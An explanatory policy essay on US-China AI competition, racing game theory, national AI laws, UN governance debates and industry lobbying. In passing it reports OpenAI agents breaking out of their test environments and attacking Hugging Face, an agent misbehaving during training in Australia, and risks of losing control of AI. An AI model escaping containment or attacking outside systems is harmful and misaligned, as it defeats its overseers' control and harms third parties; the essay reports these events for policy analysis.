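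Chinese experts have taken a similar position. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount". Gao, who advises the government but does not speak for it, wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology.

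The September statements are weaker evidence about a treaty than they seem, because Beijing was rejecting a proposal designed to keep China behind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace along with tighter export controls and a plan to keep the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". The Global Times, a state-backed Chinese newspaper, called this a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Beijing could reject such a plan and still accept equal limits on both sides. Trump, who says he opposes any international regulation of AI, has not offered equal limits, so Beijing has not had to respond to them.

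Chinese officials also acknowledge some of the danger. An updated safety framework from China's internet regulator stresses the need to watch for AI that develops beyond human control, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. China also has strict domestic rules, although Trump said it had none. But its leaders treat regulation at home and competition abroad as separate matters and still won't accept outside limits on development, as Vesti.bg's *Китай отговори* (2026) reports. Domestic rules would not reassure Washington much, because Beijing can change them whenever it likes.

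The United States argues against limits partly because China would probably not join an agreement, and China in turn has little reason to accept limits that the American president says he will never allow.

### How large the American lead is

Sacks has put America's lead over China at "only six to nine months" and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Researchers usually measure the lead as the time since the best American models reached the current level of the best Chinese models. Most estimates fall between four and eight months, and they differ partly because they compare different sets of models.

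Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported the shortest lag on 29 May 2026. Since January, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The strongest open-weight models in Epoch's ratings are Chinese, though this is not quite a comparison between China and the United States. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Each score has a wide margin of error, so the lag between any two models is approximate.

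The AI Security Institute, a British government body, also assessed Chinese open-weight models and found them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it considered the most capable Chinese model to date, and placed it about eight months behind, with the gap widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that the centre may have a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a roughly constant gap.

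China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the difference in performance at around 3 per cent, which sounds much smaller, but a percentage like this is a poor guide to time. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5.5 scores between 5 and 6 per cent higher than GPT-5, a gain that took OpenAI more than eight months.

Public benchmarks may also overstate how well open models perform. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private tests. If so, Epoch's four-month gap could be closer to eight months. The same analysis says private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

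The lead can also change quickly. Kimi K3 ranked third on one index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American chip controls may now widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months. Chinese companies have obtained nearly a quarter of their AI computing power by renting chips remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Washington's November 2026 rule targets the remote rentals.

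Even some of the strongest opponents of racing accept that the American lead over China is short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments halt progress towards AI far more intelligent than people. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned of the danger of such AI. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

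Most proposed rules would reduce the American lead much less than a pause would. Suppose the lead is six months and Chinese developers keep up their present pace. If every American developer had to hold back each model for 30 days, the longest examination period in Executive Order 14409, the lead in released models would shrink to about five months. It would then stay there, because the delays would not accumulate. A rule that made American developers 10 per cent slower would eliminate the six-month lead in five years, and one that made them 25 per cent slower would eliminate it in two.

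This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, since Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If American companies slowed down, there would be fewer new capabilities to copy. But a lead of a few months could come to matter more than it does now. American and Chinese developers both say their models already speed up their own research, according to The Decoder, so a small lead could grow.

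The government can also widen the lead, and some people in Washington argue that it should do so before it regulates. Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, asked several of them how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development. Supporters of the race argument will find her objection hard to answer unless they name a lead that would satisfy them. The administration's decisions don't indicate one either. It approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China while insisting that the lead was too valuable to risk. China, however, has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 to encourage its own chipmakers.

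### What losing the lead would cost

Trump defends the fourth premise by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also believes that winning would help the United States deal with the technology's risks, according to Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). But he has called warnings about those risks "a hoax" and said that robots would not take over the world. A more careful version of the argument doesn't depend on dismissing the risks. It holds that an authoritarian government might build the most powerful technology in history if democracies slowed down, and that this would be worse than the accidents the rules might prevent.

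Scher and colleagues reply that winning the race gives no protection against an AI system that its makers cannot control. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates are uncertain because they are opinions about something that has never happened, but a government does not need to be sure of a catastrophe to want precautions against it.

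The premise compares two products. Suppose a rule lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *a* and raises the probability of losing the lead to China by *b*. Call the harm from a catastrophe *D* and the harm from losing the lead *K*. The rule is worth having if

*a* × *D* > *b* × *K*.

Suppose a rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing the lead to China by ten. The rule is worth having only if the catastrophe would be more than ten times as bad as losing the lead. Most people would accept that human extinction is that much worse, but many would not say the same of a large cyberattack. For someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, no rule reduces the risk, so no rule with any downside is justified. But if a rule does not affect the race, any reduction in risk justifies it, at least as far as competition with China is concerned. The argument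 is therefore much weaker against incident reporting than against a cap on training.

The size of *K* is also uncertain. According to 80,000 Hours, anyone worried about the most powerful American model today should expect to worry just as much about a Chinese model in roughly six months. On that estimate, the current American lead delays Chinese capabilities but does not prevent them. The lead would matter far more if something decisive happened during those months, such as one country's AI improving itself so fast that nobody else could catch up.

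### Two games with different answers

The argument would not apply to a treaty that both countries kept. Whether they would keep it depends on how each ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain why. Suppose the United States and China each decide either to restrain their developers or to race. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the outcome's value to the United States and the second is its value to China.

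In a prisoner's dilemma, each country most prefers to race while the other holds back (4), then mutual restraint (3), then a race by both (2), and least prefers to hold back while the other races (1).

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better by one point in both cases, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't change this, because each country gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

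The stag hunt only swaps the top two outcomes, making mutual restraint worth 4 and racing alone worth 3. It is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but can each catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what the other country is likely to do. Let *p* be the probability that China shows restraint. Restraint gives the United States an average of 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*. Racing gives 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above 1/2. So even a government that wants both sides to show restraint will race if it thinks the other side will probably race.

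The threshold of 1/2 depends on the assumed payoffs. If the United States thought that restraining alone would be a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, it would need to be more than 7/8 sure that China would also restrain itself before restraint became the better choice. So premise 4 matters even in a stag hunt, because a government needs more assurance about its rival when it has a greater fear of falling behind.

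An agreement with enforcement can also change the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose other countries detect racing with probability *q* and impose a penalty *f* when they do. The average penalty for racing is then *q* × *f*. Racing was better by one point, so restraint becomes the better choice when *q* × *f* exceeds 1. If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty must be greater than 2. If it is one in ten, the penalty must be greater than 10. Better detection and heavier penalties can therefore substitute for each other, although governments may struggle to credibly threaten a country as powerful as the United States or China with a very heavy penalty.

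That result assumes that a country is penalized even if the other one is racing too. But an agreement might collapse once both had broken it, leaving nobody to punish either country. If the penalty applies only while the other country restrains itself, restraint is the better choice when *p* × *q* × *f* exceeds 1. With *q* × *f* equal to 2, for example, *p* must again be above 1/2. This kind of enforcement turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the two governments would still need some trust in each other.

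### A model of racing teams

In both games a country either races or shows restraint, but developers can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, models that choice. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

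A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A larger *μ* means that skill matters more in the race and skimping on safety matters less.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster, a loss of *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which is at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

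The table applies the paper's formulas to *μ* = 1 and shows the probability of disaster.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely in every row of the table. This holds generally when teams know either every team's capability or none, not even their own. If each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster.

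Surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams don't know where they stand, because that knowledge can give them a reason to gamble. If everyone's capability is public, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind. Public leaderboards already give American and Chinese laboratories much of this information. But this result concerns information about capability, and an agreement would also need information about precautions. The model doesn't include inspectors who could show one team that another is being careful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

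When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is its enmity, meaning how bad it considers a rival's victory. This supports Amodei's view that a larger lead leaves more room for caution. It also gives an answer to Qian's question about how far ahead is enough, since the lead has to equal the enmity for full safety. A leader that regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe needs twice the lead of one that regards it as half as bad. By this reasoning, describing the contest as one in which "whoever wins AI wins" increases the lead Americans would want before they felt safe enough to slow down.

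The paper notes that its model leaves out some features of real teams, which have partial information, feel more enmity towards some rivals than others, and adjust over time. The model also has one finishing line and one winner, and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. Real developers release one AI system after another, and a laboratory in third place could still cause an accident. The model has no government that sets a minimum level of safety, although the paper suggests that teams could agree to leave the equilibrium. That omission matters for American policy because several of the racing teams are American. A federal rule could stop them from cutting safety to get ahead of each other, even if it did nothing about the competition with China.

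### If uncontrolled AI would harm the winner too

The prisoner's dilemma assumes that racing alone is the best outcome. That is doubtful if the winner might lose control of what it builds. Suppose that any racing, by one country or both, creates a danger that costs each of them *h* on average. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, but the other three outcomes fall by *h*. With *h* = 2 the table becomes:

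| Shared danger | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| US races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Racing alone is now worse than mutual restraint, so this is a stag hunt. In general, restraint is the better choice if *p* × *h* exceeds 1. With *h* = 2, *p* must again be above 1/2. This condition has the same form as the one for a penalty that depends on the other side's restraint. A fear of accidents shared by both governments can therefore partly replace enforcement.

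Restraint is still not safe for a country acting alone. If China races, the United States faces the danger whether or not it races too, and it still gains a point by racing. Holding back alone would leave it better off only if a second racer added considerably to the danger, for example because each pushed the other to cut corners. Scher and colleagues do not rely on that possibility. They describe developers who fear a catastrophe but race anyway as stuck in a collective action problem, and they want an agreement led by the United States and China.

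Each government's decision depends on what its leaders believe, and Trump's statements do not all fit the same game. His conditional openness to guardrails suggests he might value mutual restraint. But in his Shenzhen speech against global rules he credited AI with "extraordinary prosperity", according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. A leader who thinks restraint mainly sacrifices prosperity might prefer that both countries race rather than both hold back. Game theorists call this deadlock. Better inspections would not help, because such a leader would not want the agreement even if he were certain China would keep it.

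Beijing's statements fit a stag hunt somewhat better, since its regulator takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously. The Global Times argued that excluding China from AI innovation would raise that risk. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's wish to leave AI alone with the position of Xi Jinping, China's president. But the Global Times also called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. If China's leaders share that suspicion, they will think the US is unlikely to show restraint and will keep racing, even if they also fear losing control.

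## How national approaches differ

Even if the United States and China both came to prefer restraint, they would still have to write it into rules, and governments write AI rules in very different ways.

National approaches differ in what they regulate. The EU regulates models and certain uses of AI, while China mainly regulates what AI services show to the public. The US federal government's strictest controls are on chip exports. Legal forms also differ, and include statutes with fines, mandatory registration of services before launch, and voluntary arrangements for governments to test companies' models. Governments also disagree about who should make the rules. Some want the United Nations to lead, and others want each country to legislate for itself.

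Political debate usually focuses on how strict AI rules should be, but governments also differ in their legal powers over companies and in where they want global rules made. Suppose the United States and China agreed that every frontier developer must test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and agreed on how demanding the test should be. China could add the test to the checks that companies already go through before registering a service. The American president has no such power and would have to go to Congress or ask companies to test voluntarily. If the testing were voluntary, only Chinese developers would be legally required to do it. The two governments would also have to agree on a forum. Beijing says it wants global rules made through the UN, which the White House rejects. A deal between the two alone might be possible, but it would not cover developers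 in other countries.

Strictness is also hard to compare between laws that regulate different things. Chinese rules are very strict about political speech and European rules about personal data, but a company could comply with either without checking whether its model can escape human control.

### The European Union

The AI Act sorts most AI systems by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their providers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

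Models with "systemic risk" carry further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, and a developer above it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Article 55 then requires it to:

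- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

A code of practice published in July 2025 makes this broad wording more precise. It lists four risks that developers must always examine: loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

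These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how readily it will use them.

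The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk uses, most of which were also due in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The delay does not change the timetable for frontier models. A bank that uses AI to judge loan applications, for example, will have longer to prepare than the developer of the underlying model.

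The Act does not require official approval before a general-purpose model goes on sale. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, although the duty to notify can arise during training. It is therefore debatable how far the Act applies to an agent that misbehaves during training, as OpenAI's did in Australia.

### China

Chinese developers deal with regulators earlier. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, a provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers general-purpose chatbots. The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. A technical standard expands these rules into a list of 31 risks, including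 discrimination, stolen trade secrets and unreliable answers.

Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content, with both a visible or audible mark and hidden data in the file. The latest rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, concern services that imitate a human personality. The South China Morning Post reported that month that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents of this kind. A December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, watch for emotional dependence and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide.

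None of these measures sets a compute threshold or requires developers to test for loss of control. The safety framework from China's internet regulator discusses AI beyond human control, but it is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to better monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific test for developers. The Interim Measures also do not apply to an organisation that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so on paper a laboratory could train a very dangerous system and use it internally without registering it.

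The paper may understate Beijing's control. Officials have many informal ways to influence Chinese companies, and they could easily add new tests to the registration that companies must complete before launch. But foreign governments cannot see informal pressure, so it reassures them even less than published rules do.

### The United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, and no law requires them to submit their models. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

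British ministers speak more firmly abroad. That month, Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the UN Security Council that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). A developer can still refuse to let the institute test its model.

South Korea, by contrast, has a binding law with a very small penalty. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further criteria must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a company with billions in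 revenue, the fine would matter less than the embarrassment of a public finding against it.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, expects companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it contains no fines. The EU also has an AI law, but its fines could cost a developer hundreds of millions of euros.

### One model in four places

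A hypothetical company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in December 2026 as a public chatbot in the EU, China, the UK and California. The table sets out the main AI-specific duties the company would face.

| Place | Before release | After release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce systemic risks; prepare documentation | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents | 3% of turnover, here $60 million |
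| China | Pass a security assessment; register | Filter prohibited content; label output | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |
| UK | None; testing by the AI Security Institute is voluntary | None | None |
| California | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Follow the framework; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |

General laws on privacy, consumer protection and online safety would also apply. The Chinese row is partly hypothetical for an American company, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China.

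The company could use the tests it ran for the Commission for much of the report it published in California. Those tests would help little with the Chinese assessment, which covers what the chatbot says about politics, among other things. The Commission would also learn very little from the Chinese registration about whether the model could help an attacker break into a power station. The company would need two sets of tests, and neither regulator could simply accept the other's certificate.

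In China, a service cannot lawfully open to the public until it has completed the required process, whereas in the EU and California the company decides when to release and the authorities can act afterwards. A treaty requiring "testing before release" would therefore have to settle whether developers may judge their own results.

Suppose that in January thieves copy the weights of a company's AI model, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it, and nobody is hurt. If the company follows the EU's code of practice, it has to send the Commission a first report within five days. California counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury, so the company would not have to report this one there. Britain would require a report within 72 hours if the thieves had also taken personal data and put people at risk, but it has no such rule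 for weights. Chinese rules give most network operators four hours to report a serious cyber incident, though officials would have to decide whether this theft qualified.

Stricter versions of these laws would not fix the mismatch. Even if California raised its fine a hundredfold, it would not learn of the theft, because the law's definition does not cover the theft. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked the Security Council in September 2026 for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Such a modest agreement would help more in this case than tougher national laws.

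### A panel and a dialogue at the United Nations

Bengio spoke as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 experts assess research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects, while governments and others meet at the dialogue to discuss policy. The panel's work may inform policy but must not prescribe it, and the dialogue has no power to adopt rules.

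The two bodies began with broad support. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, and Denmark, speaking for the EU, said this sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The agreement broke down when the Assembly had to appoint the experts. The vote in February 2026 was 117 to 2, and AP (2026) reported that the two opponents were the United States and Paraguay. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine abstained, and a United Nations summary records its "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee. The UN chose the experts from more than 2,600 candidates, to serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and publish a report each year, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints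 experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach of the UN's mandate, the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk reported. She also complained that the selection had been opaque and said her country would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The complaint about selection could apply to any expert committee. But the panel may only publish reports, so her objection about authority is harder to explain unless Washington expects those reports to be used later to argue for rules.

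Shortly before the General Assembly's September session, the panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the brief as part of the background to the Security Council's debate that month. A government without an AI laboratory can now read an account of such an event that comes from neither the company involved nor its home state.

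### The Security Council session

The Security Council met on 23 September 2026, at France's invitation. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it was the Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

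The UN Security Council can legally bind every member state, whereas General Assembly resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. The Council has used this power to require domestic laws before. Resolution 1540 of 2004 requires all states to outlaw the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups. A resolution against using AI to make such weapons could take the same form, without years of ratification. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so if a frontier developer is based in the United States or China, the Council cannot bind that country over its objection.

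Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Hürriyet Daily News's *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'* (2026). He said that Americans' own representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and that other governments should do the same for their people. The newspaper adds that he wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

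Australia's prime minister disclosed the Medicare incident on the day Kratsios spoke. Separate national rules do little about such a case, because the Australian government has little control over how an American laboratory trains its models.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite side. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes his attack on "certain major Powers" that try to keep their technological edge through monopoly. He said large technology companies should submit to legal regulation and public oversight. According to the Russian outlet CNews, which cited Politico, he also wanted a consensus-based global system as soon as possible, with technical standards, better legal rules and emergency measures.

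Fu's proposals may prove less demanding than they sound. In a consensus-based system, any state can block a rule, so China could block any limit it disliked. Fu also gave development the same importance as safety. The reports of his speech mention no cap on training and no inspection of Chinese laboratories. The two governments therefore differed more clearly over the forum than over what it should decide.

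Other members did not fully side with either of them. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, wanted countries to make rules together within the UN and said the pace of development must match people's ability to control the risks, Xinhua reported. Russia's delegate said each state should decide its own controls, which is close to the American view, but he also wanted a consensus-based dialogue between governments.

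### China's alternative institution

China has argued for a central UN role for some time. In July 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI cooperation, which asked wealthier countries to help developing ones gain access to AI. Fu called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" at the time, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. The United States supported the resolution, and China had supported an American one earlier that year.

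China also plans its own institution. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials say it would help countries share technology and coordinate their rules, and would complement the UN, but it could also compete with the UN for attention. If it had its own members, staff and technical standards, countries that wanted Chinese models or training programmes would have a practical reason to work there, even while the UN remained the official centre of the discussion.

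American officials see this as an argument against common institutions, because the host of a standards body has some influence over its standards. But by refusing to take part, the United States makes it easier for China to gain that influence. It is also unclear whether the organisation would do anything about dangerous models. Its declared purpose is cooperation and wider access to AI, so countries are unlikely to use it to negotiate limits on building AI.

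### The vote of November 2026

Two months after the Security Council session, a Russian draft divided the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all 193 UN members consider economic and development questions. According to 72news.ru, the draft's title referred to supporting the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the draft had 13 points, covered only non-military AI and called for respect for human rights throughout a system's life. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

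The UN committee approved the AI governance draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian news reports gave 42 abstentions. On the UN's figures, about two-fifths of member states voted in favour. Nakanune.ru reported that Brazil, China, Egypt and India were among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to take up the draft in December. Approving it would not create a legal duty for any state or company.

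The US delegation said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion there had begun, EconoTimes reports. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus.

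The EU had welcomed the panel and the dialogue in 2025 and voted to appoint the experts, so its vote in November is poor evidence that it opposes a UN role. Its concern was that the text might alter arrangements it had helped to negotiate. Mexico voted in favour but shared some of that concern, and asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies.

Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, gave another explanation, saying Western states were using tricks to delay important decisions. According to the Russian business daily Vedomosti, the draft warned against a handful of companies and countries monopolizing AI and called for wider access. CNews reported that sharing technology met particular resistance. The EU's stated objection was to how the draft handled other negotiations, though Western governments may well have also disliked the passages on monopoly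 and access. It is difficult to say how much the sponsor's identity added to the EU's objection.

The Assembly's decisions suggest that agreement has become harder, though they concerned different questions and so do not measure a single trend. It created the panel without a vote in August 2025 and appointed the members over two objections in February 2026. In November, 57 states voted against a text meant to support the panel. The votes show that states which want the UN to discuss AI can still oppose each other over how it should do so.

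### What developing countries ask for

The Group of 77 represents most developing countries at the UN. When the Assembly set up the panel, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group and China, called for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance", the United Nations recorded. He also asked for fair access to the technology and help with skills, infrastructure and institutions. At the November vote, Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using AI as well as in setting its rules.

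These demands are much more about access to AI and a seat in negotiations than about limits on developers. That is understandable in a country with no frontier laboratory, little computing power and urgent uses for AI in clinics and schools. A cap on training in California or Beijing might make such a country safer, but it could also delay a tool the country wants. Its government could agree to a cap without restricting any developer at home, but the cap would not provide the access or the seat it has asked for.

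The demand for a seat in negotiations is well founded. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Only seven countries took part in all of them, and 118, mainly in the global South, took part in none. If one of those smaller groups drafted an agreement, most countries would see it only after it was finished.

Some countries need funding as well as an invitation to take part in international talks on AI. Zambia abstained in November because there was no secured funding for developing and least developed countries to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue, EconoTimes reported. It wanted resources for delegates to attend and follow the negotiations, which would cost very little compared with what one frontier laboratory spends on computing.

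Developing countries could not bind the United States or China to a rule on frontier AI, even if they all voted for one, but they could help or obstruct such a rule. Some of them host data centres and chip suppliers, and a developer under strict rules at home might look for a country with fewer. Negotiators who wanted these countries to turn that business away would have to offer something in return. Developing countries have asked for access to AI and a say in how it is governed.

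## What AI companies oppose and what they support

The companies that a rule on frontier AI would bind also try to influence it, and their positions vary too much for "industry resistance" to be a good description. A company may oppose any new duty, or only duties that differ from one place to another. It may support a duty that it already meets, or accept a costly new one if its rivals must accept it too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each taken more than one of these positions since 2024, sometimes at the same time in different places.

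### Four positions

Hardly any large developer now says it opposes all new legal duties. The investor Marc Andreessen was a vocal opponent of AI regulation in 2023, when his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, first registered to lobby the federal government, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Companies more often object to a specific law or code. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, though it still has to obey the AI Act itself. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

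Trade groups object mainly to differences between state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut, SB 5, at a hearing in March 2026. In May it asked the governor to veto the bill, warning of "a fragmented regulatory environment", Broadband Breakfast reports. He signed it. A trade group can make this complaint about any state law, whatever the law requires. Meta has taken a similar position and set up its own super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections, partly to counter state regulation of AI, Gold (2025) reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

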